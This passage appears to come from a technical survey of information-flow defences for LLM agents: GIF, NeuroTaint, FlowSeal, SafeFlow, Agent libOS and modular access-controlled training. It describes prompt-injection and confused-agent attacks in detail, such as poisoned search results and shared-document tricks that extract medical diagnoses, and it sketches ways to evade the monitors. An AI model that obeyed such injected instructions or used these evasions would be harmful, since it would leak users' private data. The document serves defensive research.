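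Computing every slope would take thousands of passes through a large model for each output token. Štorek and colleagues therefore send a few random nudges through the network and back, and use the results to estimate the sum of the λᵢ. This sum, multiplied by a constant, is never less than the exact score. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the crudest estimate ranked the input tokens almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But even the most careful estimate of the scores' sizes had a relative error of 36%, so a rule that blocks everything above a fixed number of bits would be unreliable. They use only the rankings in their main tests.

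They consider two kinds of declassifier. One blocks the action if too many of the highest-scoring tokens come from forbidden text. The other gives a language model the highest-scoring passages, the user's task and the proposed action, and asks whether to allow the action. This lets the system accept harmless influence, such as a supplier's address copied from the supplier's own email, but the decision depends on a model's judgement and no longer has a mathematical guarantee.

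### How well the rankings separate attacks from ordinary runs

The group tested GIF on runs of agents built with six open models, from Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) to OpenAI's GPT OSS (120 billion). The prompt injections came from two test suites, AgentDojo and MSB. A third suite, AgentDAM, tests whether agents reveal private information unnecessarily while using GitLab, Reddit and shopping sites.

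For the first kind of declassifier, the researchers took the 50 highest-ranked tokens and counted how many belonged to the injection or the private data. The figures below give the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, averaged over the six models. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
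|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Simpler slopes, for the chosen token only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention, as in RTBAS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The method in the last row, taken from the RTBAS defence, uses the weights by which a model combines earlier tokens. GIF clearly beats it on average. But the method in the middle row does almost as well as GIF without any bound on mutual information, so the theorem explains little of GIF's practical success.

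GIF did much worse on confidentiality than on prompt injection. The abstract claims near-perfect recall, meaning that GIF finds almost all violations, but recall doesn't measure false alarms. GIF's confidentiality score of 0.75 means that it rated many harmless runs higher than leaking ones. The scoring program in the test also had labels for the individual tokens that were malicious or private. A company's labels would mark a whole email as untrusted, including the parts an agent should use.

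A language model making the final decision performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well with only the one to three passages GIF selected as with the full record of the run. Weak models gained the most. With three passages, the smallest Qwen model matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than an eightieth of the cost. On those two suites, using a single passage reduced the declassifier's token use by 63–73%, not counting the computation of the scores. The reduction on AgentDAM was only 19–24%, because its records contain less irrelevant material.

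The tests also compared GIF with GPT-5.5 as a way to find influential tokens. Across the tests, GIF separated violations from other runs about 11% better and cost an average of $16, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5.

GIF needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their best models. The researchers therefore used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to score runs from much larger models. The detection results changed by less than one percentage point, even for the 120-billion-parameter model from another family. Using a small model for scoring makes GIF more practical, but the bound then applies to that model, not the one that acted. The similar results also suggest that much of what GIF detects is in the text itself, such as an address that appears in both an injection and a tool call.

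Two runs show where a graded measure helps. In one, an agent partly obeyed an injection by sending an email to the attacker's address, but with the wrong contents. The test suite recorded a failed attack, while GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address back to the injection. In the other, an agent turned a user's private notes into a Reddit comment that named a neighbour but left out a home address. GIF assigned zero flow to the home address, whereas attention assigned it 9%.

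Štorek and colleagues describe this ability to "certify zero flow" as an advantage, but "certify" is too strong for a local measure, as the example of the two memos shows. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives an empirical reason for caution. In its experiments, a model's ordinary outputs carried some information about a secret in its context, even when the model correctly refused to reveal it. An observer could infer facts about a user's stored memories from routine answers.

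### NeuroTaint: reconstructing the path afterwards

GIF measures influence within one call to a model. An agent's run may contain dozens of calls, with text saved in one session and retrieved in another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reads the complete log of a run and looks for paths from sources, such as web pages and emails, to sinks, such as tools that send messages or run code. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it works after the run has finished, so it can show an administrator what happened but can't stop a leak in progress.

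NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Content.** An agent reads a web page whose hidden text asks it to include a confidential patient note in a memo, reworded in an analyst's language. The memo describes the patient's cancer treatment without repeating the note.
- **Influence on a decision.** A poisoned search result says that all results must go to an outside server before any other step. The agent changes tools and sends its research there, although the message contains none of the poisoned text.
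- **Memory.** An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast in one session, and several days later another session puts the figure in a report.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, also concludes from the second kind that text can cause harm through its influence even if no one can find it in the output.

For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first searches for copied or reworded content. It goes through four checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

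1. Does a unique code that NeuroTaint attached to the source appear in the call?
2. Do the source and the call share a sequence of characters, in order but possibly with gaps, at least 15% as long as the shorter text?
3. Is their similarity in meaning at least 0.60, according to a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers? The limit is 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. Does any small section of the source pass the test in step 3, when the whole page would dilute the match?

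If none of the checks finds a match, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by a neutral message such as "No relevant information found", and has it predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model predicts that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports an influence on the decision. This resembles removing a document and regenerating the answer, but the model only predicts what the agent would have done, and the confidence it states isn't a measured probability.

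NeuroTaint follows data through memory by saving the source's label next to the stored text and restoring it on retrieval. Retrieval alone raises no alarm, because the later call still has to pass one of the checks. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that these labels have no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who can change the stored data might also be able to change its label.

### 400 scenarios, half with a flow

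Existing test suites record whether an agent did something unsafe, not which source caused it, so Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 20 scenarios for each of 20 widely used agent frameworks. Half of the 400 scenarios are designed so that a source affects a sink, while in the other half both may appear but the source shouldn't affect the sink. Two of the researchers checked the templates and some sample runs before the team scored any detector. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini. For a scenario to count as flagged, a detector had to flag it in at least three of five runs.

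The group compared NeuroTaint with its own setup of FIDES, as an example of conventional label tracking:

| Scenarios with a flow | Number | Missed by NeuroTaint | Missed by FIDES setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text copied wholly or partly | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Content spread over several fragments | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 | 25 |
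| Influence on a decision | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Sources marked trusted or left unlabelled | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Borderline similarity | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **13** | **92** |

| Scenarios without a flow | Number | False alarms, NeuroTaint | False alarms, FIDES setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and output on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
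| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **16** | **106** |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every scenario in which the source and the output shared only a topic. An employee who reads web pages about a product and then writes about it would create such cases all day. They made up only 7% of the test scenarios without a flow, so the false-alarm rate in office work would probably be higher than the overall 8%.

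The scenarios also suit NeuroTaint because the researchers designed the groups of positive cases around the kinds of evidence its checks are meant to detect, including 15 cases with an exact code to find. On two older suites, where the labels record only unsafe actions, the two systems performed almost identically.

### Is this a fair test of taint tracking?

The comparison is weaker evidence about strict labels than the totals suggest. Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a check for a known path from a source tool to a sink tool, but in the original design, every tool call takes the label of the planner's entire context. If the poisoned search result had entered that context, the redirected message would have been untrusted, and the policy on consequential calls could have blocked it without determining why the agent changed tools. On four frameworks, the FIDES setup raised no alarm in any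 of the 80 scenarios, possibly because it was not connected to them correctly.

A complete join would have caught every flow from a correctly labeled source, provided that the labels survived in storage. It would also have flagged many of the 140 scenarios in which an unrelated source and sink both appear. The table shows a milder form of this tradeoff for NeuroTaint, with fewer missed flows but more false alarms.

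TaintBench labels each scenario by what it should do, not by what happens in a given run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger model refusing some attacks before they reach a sink. A detector that correctly reports no flow in such a run is still scored as missing one, so the 55% figure does not separate attacks that failed from attacks that NeuroTaint overlooked.

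The audit has low overhead. It added a quarter of a second per unit of execution on average, and each question about a decision used 457 tokens. In a test of a second stage, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. It blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and rejected all 16 false alarms, though its instructions told it to treat the artificial test codes as sensitive data.

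### Graded labels

GIF and NeuroTaint both produce a number instead of the label that a conventional tracker produces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests attaching such numbers to data permanently. Each output would carry graded labels recording how much information it contains about each labelled input. The paper also proposes measuring the effect of removing or altering an input, and studying the model's internals closely enough to replace the model with a readable algorithm that a tracker could follow.

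Ana's draft might then carry the label "price list 40 bits, email 15 bits, memo 0.01 bits". A policy could let the customer read any text with less than 0.1 bits from the memo, including this draft, whereas under hard labels only Ana may read it.

Graded labels are more difficult to combine than hard labels. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin and writes the result in one note. In a second note it writes "same" or "different", depending on whether the coin matches the memo's answer about the 20% discount, with heads counting as yes and tails as no. Each note alone carries zero bits about the memo, so the two labels add up to zero, but anyone who has both notes can work out the answer. A join of hard labels avoids this problem because the second note takes the memo's label however random it looks.

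### The argument over thresholds

Štorek and colleagues consider noninterference too strong a goal for language models, because a tracker that forbids all influence blocks useful work. Their argument is strongest for an assistant like Ana's, where the memo barely influences most drafts but the join still blocks them all.

With a threshold, somebody has to decide how much leakage to accept, and small leaks add up. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits per reply could leak the whole code over 200 replies. The system could keep a running total for each secret and stop at a fixed limit, but a busy assistant would eventually reach that limit, so label creep would only be delayed.

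An average can also hide a rare but complete leak. An assistant that prints the full code in one reply in a thousand, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks an average of 0.02 bits per reply. This is less than the leak from the closing that matches the memo 60% of the time. For other secrets, such as the discount, an attacker wants only a single bit.

The more serious objection is that attackers who know the measure could design inputs that score low on it. Neither group tested such an attack. The example of the two memos suggests that an attacker might evade GIF by writing an instruction so forceful that the model becomes certain of its choice and small changes to the input no longer affect it. An attacker might evade NeuroTaint's similarity checks by asking for the secret in a form that doesn't resemble the source. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* criticises similarity measures for failing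 on short or rearranged outputs, where distance in meaning doesn't track leakage. "Kind regards" is such an output, though NeuroTaint might still catch it by asking about the agent's decision, if the model that answers detects the hidden line.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects any defence whose security boundary is a model's judgement, because nobody can state exactly what the model will permit. A fixed threshold on a computed score is more predictable, but it guarantees only that the score is low. For GIF, a low score implies a small leak only near the actual input, and NeuroTaint has no theorem linking the two.

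A company could still use the scores without relying on them to decide what to release. Ana's draft would keep its strict label and wait for her approval, while software highlighted the parts of the memo and the email that had influenced it most. She would have less to read, and a high score on the customer's hidden line might make her notice the instruction about the closing. If the score was low, she would approve the reply as before.

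## FlowSeal: deciding when private information may be released

When Ana approves her reply to the customer, she declassifies it because she has judged it harmless. All strict designs need a step like this, since useful work often means telling one person something that came from another person's private data. For example, an assistant that arranges a medical appointment has to reveal something about the patient. A tracker can show that a message may contain private data, but a fixed rule, a language model or a person has to decide whether to send it.

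FlowSeal lets a model make part of the decision about releasing private information and uses ordinary code to ensure that the agent can't skip that decision. Researchers from four University of California campuses presented it in September 2026 in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In their main example, Jane's agent has Mark Evans's diagnosis of depression and anxiety, and his former wife, Emily, tries to get it from the agent through ordinary requests. The researchers exclude prompt injections and compromised tools from the threats they consider.

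### How a confused agent gets round its instructions

The usual way to protect private information is to tell the agent's model to be careful. One elaborate set of instructions came from SPR, an earlier project that used language models to improve attacks and defences in turn. Under these instructions, when someone requests information, the agent must check the sender's identity, ask the data's owner for consent, and share nothing until a genuine reply arrives. In the group's tests, attackers who invented an emergency or forged a message of consent obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items.

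The procedure starts only if the model notices that someone has requested information. The group found three ways to keep it from noticing:

- present the disclosure as teamwork, such as filling in part of a shared document;
- have the agent correct a list of true and false statements, so that the entries it leaves in place reveal which are true;
- split the request between two channels, so that the agent doesn't connect it with the disclosure.

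In one recorded run, the model classified its work as "an internal coordination task" and wrote the diagnoses into a shared page without starting the consent procedure.

The shared-document attack obtained 31.8% of the private items when the agent had SPR's first, simpler instructions and 52.2% when it had the more elaborate step-by-step procedure. The group's explanation is that the model decides whether the protection applies by reading a conversation that the attacker partly writes.

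### A register, a checkpoint and a one-word answer

FlowSeal keeps a register of private records. Each record contains the text, its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. The owner can fill in the register by hand, or software can fill it in from contact lists and document permissions.

Software also tracks which records might have influenced the agent's output. It counts every registered record as a possible influence from the start, and adds any new ones it finds in tool-call results. A summary of several records takes the restrictions of all of them, as under the join. The tracker therefore can't miss a registered record, but it also rules out very few, so FlowSeal relies mostly on the check on outgoing messages.

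Code intercepts every call that writes or shares something, and handles it as follows:

1. If the recipient is on a trusted list, the message goes out.
2. If the recipient is on a blocked list, the software stops the message.
3. For anyone else, the software collects the records that this recipient may not receive. If there are none, the message goes out.
4. Otherwise, a separate model receives those records and the proposed message, and answers either SAFE or BLOCKED.

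The checking model doesn't receive the conversation, so Emily can't influence its decision by saying that she and Jane are only working together. Its output includes no explanation, because an explanation could reveal something from a record. Before sharing a protected record, the agent can ask the software to seek the owner's consent.

The group proves that nothing derived from a private record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. The proof therefore guarantees that the check takes place, but experiments are needed to test whether the model's answer is correct.

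### One message through the checkpoint

Suppose Emily creates a shared page and asks Jane's agent to add professional notes about Mark. The register holds three of his records: the two diagnoses and a note that his depression has recently worsened.

1. The agent takes the request for routine teamwork. It doesn't seek consent, and tries to write clinical details into the page.
2. Code intercepts the call. Emily's status is unknown, and she may not receive any of the three records.
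3. The checking model compares the records with the proposed notes and answers BLOCKED.
4. The agent receives an error message and tries again with a vague entry about supporting the client through standard wellness measures.
5. The checking model answers SAFE, and the entry appears on the page.

The agent misunderstood the situation throughout, but the diagnoses stayed private. The second entry does confirm that Mark is receiving support. The checker's instructions are to block anything that confirms a protected record, even indirectly, so a stricter reading of them might have blocked this entry too.

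A conventional tracker would have blocked both versions, because rewording a text doesn't change its label. FlowSeal can release the second because it has a model read the text. It could also send Ana's customer a reply that quotes only the price list, without waiting for her approval, and block one that quotes the discount memo. But it would probably allow both "Kind regards" and "Best wishes", since neither resembles anything in the memo.

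The checker's decisions can also reveal private information. Suppose Emily gets the agent to copy guesses about Mark's health onto the page, one at a time. If the checker blocks "Mark has depression" and passes "Mark has asthma", she learns that the blocked guess was right. The group designed its attacks to fool agents that rely on instructions, so its tests don't show how well FlowSeal resists this kind of leak.

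### Leaks and completed tasks

The main tests used 105 scenarios, each run three times. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-R1 judged what had leaked. The table compares FlowSeal with SPR's step-by-step consent procedure.

| Attack | Private items leaked, SPR procedure | Private items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Forged consent | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Correcting a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
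| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The results for the shared document were similar when other models ran the agent. FlowSeal leaked 1.9% of the items with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 59.2% and 61.9% for the SPR procedure.

Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, such as a question from Emily about general ways to support Mark. The SPR procedure allowed only 44.7%, while SPR's first instructions allowed 75.9% but gave much weaker protection. The group reports no success rate for an agent with no defence. The closest substitute is FlowSeal with its interception switched off, which completed 81.2% and leaked 28.4% under the shared-document attack. Interception therefore seems to lower the completion rate by about nine percentage points.

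The group also replaced the checking model with a rule that always answered BLOCKED for unknown recipients. The agents then completed none of the harmless requests, because every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent. A strict label can therefore block harmless releases when nobody is available to lower it. This version still leaked 1.3% of the items. Either the judging model made mistakes or some text left by a route that the code didn't intercept, so differences of about one percentage point in these results mean little.

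FlowSeal's instructions tell the agent which records are protected and how to seek consent. In a further test, the group removed these instructions but kept the interception and the checking model, and the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 8.8%. This casts doubt on the group's claim that the instructions are a convenience and that security doesn't depend on them. The checker apparently misses more when the agent isn't also trying to keep private data out of its messages.

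FlowSeal often failed to release private information when it should have. In a test where the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the correct outcome, agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while those with SPR's instructions delivered 61% to 67%. The group attributes this to fewer requests for consent, but that can explain only part of the gap, because requests fell by just over a quarter compared with SPR's first instructions, while disclosures fell by almost half.

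The register is another weak point because FlowSeal, like Copilot's exclusion rules, protects only information that somebody has marked. In one scenario, an agent revealed a detail about someone's health that nobody had registered, so the checking model had nothing to compare it with.

### Who enforces the policy in FIDES?

According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, ordinary software in FIDES checks every tool call that the language model proposes, and the model has no part in deciding whether the call passes. This contradicts the group's claim that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, from which the group concludes that a confused agent would defeat FIDES too.

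In Emily's case, only Mark and Jane would be permitted to read Mark's records, but Emily could read the shared page, so FIDES's confidentiality policy would block the notes regardless of how the model classified them. A developer who used only the policy that requires a trusted decision would have less protection, because FIDES normally treats a user's messages as trusted. If the software passed Emily's request to the agent as a user's message, that policy would let the notes through. The cause would be a labeling error, and the model would still have no role in enforcement.

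The group didn't test FIDES, partly because it couldn't connect the software to its scenarios, so the claim has no experimental support either. FIDES does have more trouble releasing harmless text that a model wrote with private records in its context, although restricted answers give it a limited way to do so. The description fits FlowSeal better, because a model makes FlowSeal's final decision about unknown recipients, as in one version of GIF.

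### SafeFlow: a model may give evidence but not permission

Two other designs from 2026 don't let a model authorise a release. The first, *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), protects groups of agents that share a task. One agent might read a configuration file, a second rewrite the access token it contains, and a third email the result to an outsider. Each step can look reasonable when checked on its own.

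SafeFlow labels sensitive data and credentials at their source and copies the labels along every message between agents. It holds back actions such as outside messages, privileged commands and deletions until it has reconstructed the whole path. Fixed rules then release an action only if:

- the task requires it;
- the task authorises its target;
- the path contains no forbidden combination, such as a credential reaching an outside recipient.

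A model may point to passages that bear on these conditions, but its explanation can't remove a label. Taken literally, the third condition stops all labelled private data from leaving, even when the task is to send it. Ana's reply would therefore stay blocked if it drew on the memo. To address false alarms, Dai and colleagues suggest allowing releases that a task requires.

Models still assign many of the labels and summarise the information each agent has. If a model fails to identify a file as sensitive, the rules find no forbidden combination. The model can't grant permission, but its mistake can cause the system to treat permission as unnecessary. The same happens if the system's records don't link the agent that read a file to the agent that sent it.

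Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four suites, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the defending model. The share of successful attacks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. When attackers disguised the tools they used, hid signs of sensitive data or split the work differently, 22.7% of attacks succeeded on average. False claims of authorisation in retrieved text raised the rate only to 15.4%. These figures aren't comparable with FlowSeal's, because the suites also include attacks that run dangerous code or misuse websites without taking private data.

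### Agent libOS: permission for one message

In the second design, a person makes the exceptions. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software that runs agents and controls their access to files, tools and network services. The software keeps the strict join and does not drop a document's label just because a model seems to have ignored the document. The company running the software registers each destination and the most sensitive data it may receive, and an agent can't declare a destination trusted.

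For some destinations, the company can allow exceptions up to a set level of sensitivity. The software then asks a person to approve the message's release. The approval covers one exact text, one recipient, and particular versions of the source documents, so it no longer applies if the agent changes the text. It works only once and expires at a deadline. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the software treats the approval as used and doesn't send the message again.

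This prevents the failure in Dongol's example, in which Alice approved one reply and her agent sent a different message. Consent in FlowSeal is broader, because it makes the recipient trusted for the records in the request. The published pseudocode seems broader still, because it sends any message to a trusted recipient without checking the register. If the real software does the same, Mark's consent to share one diagnosis with Emily would give her access to all his records.

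In Agent libOS, the source documents keep their labels after a release, so the next message needs a new decision. A release also affects only secrecy, so it cannot waive a tool's requirement that data have a minimum level of trust. Ana could approve disclosing a figure from the memo, but she still couldn't send her draft if the sending tool did not accept text influenced by a stranger's email.

An optional classifier can flag a request for human review, but it can't supply a missing permission. Zhang keeps it switched off by default.

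Zhang reports that in 33 scripted tasks, the software allowed every authorised action and no unauthorised ones. These tests show that the software followed its rules, but they don't measure whether people release the right messages. Requiring a new decision for every message also means that people are asked more often, which makes them more likely to approve carelessly.

### When harmless facts reveal a secret together

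All three designs mainly label separate pieces of data, but some secrets exist only in the combination. Suppose Ana's assistant may tell anyone that the chief executive will be in Lyon on Tuesday, that the finance director has cancelled her holiday to travel there, and that a rival's board meets there that day. Together, these facts suggest a takeover. A tracker would label the combination public, because the join of any number of public labels is public. ADEPT-50's high-water mark would likewise have labelled a combination of unclassified files unclassified.

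United States secrecy rules address this through classification by compilation. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. An official therefore has to consider what the items mean together, because this cannot be calculated from their existing labels.

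A company could come closer to this rule by registering the combination as a secret of its own. If FlowSeal's register contained a record of the takeover talks, the checking model might block a message that listed all three facts. It would probably pass them in three separate messages, because it examines one message at a time. The group acknowledges that an attacker could split a protected fact this way, but it didn't test this. A defence would need to track what each recipient already knows. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* mentions Anosy, an earlier system that does this. Agent libOS has a similar problem, since a person who approves the third message may have forgotten the first two.

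SafeFlow has an optional label for risks that arise from combining facts about a person. Data with this label can't go to an outsider or onto a public site without explicit evidence for its release. Two further labels cover the re-identification of anonymous records and the hiding of information in formatting, order or file names. The label for hidden information might catch the customer's trick with the closing of Ana's email. Adding all three labels reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.7% to 10.4%, but Dai and colleagues don't report a separate result for any of them. Software or a model must detect the risk before a rule can act on it.

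### When the right recipient depends on the purpose

A list of permitted recipients doesn't record why someone may receive the information. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, the person it is about and the terms on which it is shared. For example, Mark's doctor may tell a pharmacist about his depression so that she can fill a prescription. If the pharmacist is also Mark's landlord, the doctor may not tell her to help her decide whether to renew his lease, but a list that names her as a permitted recipient would allow that too.

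An attacker can mislead software that considers the purpose of a disclosure by supplying a false one. PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence, has a model judge whether each disclosure fits the norms of its context. The FlowSeal paper compared the two defences using real Gmail and Notion accounts that held invented data. In one run, the attacker's page claimed to coordinate medical treatment, and PrivacyChecker accepted this purpose and approved the disclosure. Overall, 34.7% of the private items leaked with PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal, although the count included only facts that appeared word for word.

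FlowSeal resisted the false purpose because its checking model is never given any purpose, true or false. For the same reason, that model can't recognise a real medical emergency in which a hospital needs Mark's diagnosis before he can reply.

A purpose therefore needs a trustworthy source, just as a label does. Agent libOS can tie each release to a task description that the company wrote beforehand and that the agent can't broaden. SafeFlow requires a release to be necessary for the task, but a model may supply the evidence that it is. FlowSeal's request for consent includes the purpose of the disclosure, so Mark can take it into account. But the agent writes that part, and if Emily has misled the agent, Mark may be reading her explanation in the agent's words.

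## Separate model parts for separate data: mixed sensitivity in training

A model can reveal documents that aren't in its context if it was trained on them. Suppose Ana's company fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further) on the company's price lists, contracts and personnel files. Each document slightly changes the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to compute every answer. Any later answer may therefore depend on any training record, so by the worst-case argument, the answer's label is the join of all the records' labels.

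Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* that, strictly, only people cleared for all of a model's training data, if there are any, could safely use the model. Offering it to anyone else amounts to declassifying the data. This is a practical danger because language models sometimes reproduce training text almost word for word. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn of the same leak in companies that fine-tune models on internal data.

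Mixing data in a model's weights is harder to undo than mixing it in a context. An assistant can empty its context and start again, but a company that wants to remove one contract from the weights generally has to retrain the model. Some methods try to make a trained model forget, but *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found them to suppress knowledge without erasing it. Further training can bring the knowledge back.

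Differential privacy is a partial remedy. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one contributor's data can change the result, with the limit set by a parameter ε. At ε = 8, which researchers have used with GPT-2, an output can be up to e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely with a given record as without it. Training with ε at this level has stopped some practical attacks, but only ε = 0 gives noninterference, which requires the model to ignore the sensitive data. The protection also weakens when many records contain the same secret, as a company's documents about one project often do.

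### A module for each security domain

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train on restricted data while preserving noninterference. This early result was first posted in 2023 and tested on GPT-2 and OPT, older models from OpenAI and Meta.

They divide the training data into security domains, each with its own access rules. They start from a model trained on public data, freeze its weights, and train a separate small module, called an expert, on each domain. In most of their tests, the expert is an adapter, which adds a few layers to each block of the network. With the smallest GPT-2, an adapter has 14 million trainable parameters, compared with 117 million in the full model, and training one gave almost the same accuracy as retraining the full model.

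When a user sends a query, software activates only the modules for domains that the user may read. The guarantee adapts noninterference, previously defined by comparing two runs of a program, to training. If two training sets differ only in domains the user may not read, the resulting models must give each possible output the same probability for every query the user sends.

Switching off the forbidden modules isn't enough to keep their data from influencing the output. Many language models already contain modules called experts and activate a few at a time, but the gate that chooses among them usually learns from all the training data. Its choice between two permitted modules could therefore reveal something about a forbidden one. Tiwari and colleagues needed a gate that uses only permitted data.

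### A query from someone cleared for two domains of three

Suppose the company has 30,000 Sales documents, 10,000 Legal documents and 60,000 Personnel documents. Ana may read Sales and Legal, and asks the assistant to continue a contract clause about discounts. With invented similarities and probabilities, the query proceeds as follows:

1. **Permissions.** Software looks up Ana's access rights and leaves Personnel out of every later step.
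2. **Similarity.** A public model turns part of Ana's text into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for each permitted domain. Sales scores 0.70 and Legal scores 0.50.
3. **Size.** Modules with more training data tend to be better, so the software adds 0.4 times each domain's share of the documents Ana may read. Sales gets 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.00, and Legal gets 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.60.
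4. **Selection.** The software activates the highest-scoring modules, up to three by default. Here it activates both.
5. **Combination.** Each module predicts the next token, and the module that has better predicted the text so far gets more weight. If the weights are 0.8 for Sales and 0.2 for Legal, and the modules give "discount" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

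If the company replaced every personnel file and retrained that module, the result would still be 0.25. A designer could easily lose this property in step 3. If the software had calculated each share from all 100,000 documents, Sales would have scored 0.82 and Legal 0.54, and both scores would have depended on how many personnel files the company holds.

A faster version of the gate seems to have a leak of this kind. To avoid comparing a query with thousands of domains, it sorts similar domains into groups beforehand and searches only the closest group. Tiwari and colleagues calculate the centre of each group from permitted domains only, but they use every domain to form the groups. New personnel files could therefore move Legal out of the group that contains Sales, which might change the modules that Ana's query activates. The leak would probably be small, but it would still violate their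 definition. The version in the example compares the query with each permitted domain separately, so it avoids the problem.

### What the tests on GPT-2 and OPT measured

The researchers tested GPT-2 on comments from 50 subreddits (Reddit's discussion groups) and OPT on 79 public code repositories from GitHub. They treated each subreddit or repository as a security domain and drew hundreds of random sets of access rights. They measured accuracy by perplexity, where lower is better. They compared the modular models with the original models, which had not been trained on these domains.

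For users with access to every domain, perplexity fell by 38% on Reddit and by 44% to 62% on code, depending on the programming language. For users with access to one subreddit, it fell by 11.5% on average. A single model fine-tuned on all the data, with no access control, reduced perplexity by 48% on Reddit and about 75% on code, so separating the data made the improvement smaller even for users who could access all of it.

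In a test with GPT-2 Large and 10,000 domains, the added delay was at most 1.9%. Writing 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4. But the test ran three modules at once on three graphics processors, so it needed about three times the hardware. Merging the chosen modules into one avoids the extra hardware, but reduced the improvement on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

The simulated domains can show whether the gate finds useful modules and whether combining them helps. They are probably easier for the gate to tell apart than a company's domains, because the gate matches topics and subreddits differ by topic. A company may give two teams separate access to very similar documents. Even on Reddit, the gate needed around 8,000 tokens to recognise some domains, far more than most questions contain.

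The tests also removed the domain that a text came from, to imitate a user without access to it. Accuracy hardly fell when many other domains were available. On code, this may be partly because some repositories were near-copies of others. Judging by their names, three of the Python repositories are versions of the same Microsoft toolkit, so removing one leaves much the same code available in the others.

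None of these measurements tests secrecy. The guarantee comes from the design, and it fails if someone files a personnel document under Sales.

### Training compared with filtered retrieval

A company can avoid the problem by not training on restricted documents. The assistant instead uses a public model and retrieves only documents that the user may read. Wutschitz and colleagues compared this approach with two kinds of fine-tuning. For a group of users U, let D_U be the documents that every member may read. A separate model trained on D_U for each group satisfies noninterference, and so does a public model that retrieves only from D_U. But the number of possible groups doubles with each new user, so training a model for each group soon becomes impractical.

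They tested the approaches with GPT-3 on scientific articles, treating the authors as users who could read only their own work. The model had to predict the rest of an abstract from its first 10%. The table shows the perplexity on 50 abstracts from each collection:

| Approach | Elsevier articles | arXiv articles |
|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
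| Separate model for each abstract's authors | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from the authors' articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

Retrieval did at least as well as separate models and needed no training on private data. But the task favoured retrieval, because the permitted documents included the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. In a larger test without that article, retrieval still beat the public model, with perplexities of 9.71 against 10.9 on Elsevier and 10.6 against 12.6 on arXiv.

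Fine-tuning on all the data hardly helped GPT-3 and made it worse on the arXiv articles, but it had greatly improved GPT-2 on Reddit. Some of the gain from expert modules may therefore be due to how little GPT-2 had learned before fine-tuning. The texts and training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

Retrieval also handles permission changes better. If Ana loses access to one contract, retrieval can exclude it from her next query. With expert modules, the company can withdraw her access to the whole Legal domain just as quickly, but moving one contract to a stricter domain requires retraining the module that learned from it.

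Tiwari and colleagues consider training and retrieval complementary. They expect training to be better for adopting a writing style, learning specialised vocabulary or absorbing large amounts of material. Retrieved text lengthens every prompt, so each query takes more computation. A company could use both and apply the same access rights to documents and modules.

### Later models with built-in permissions

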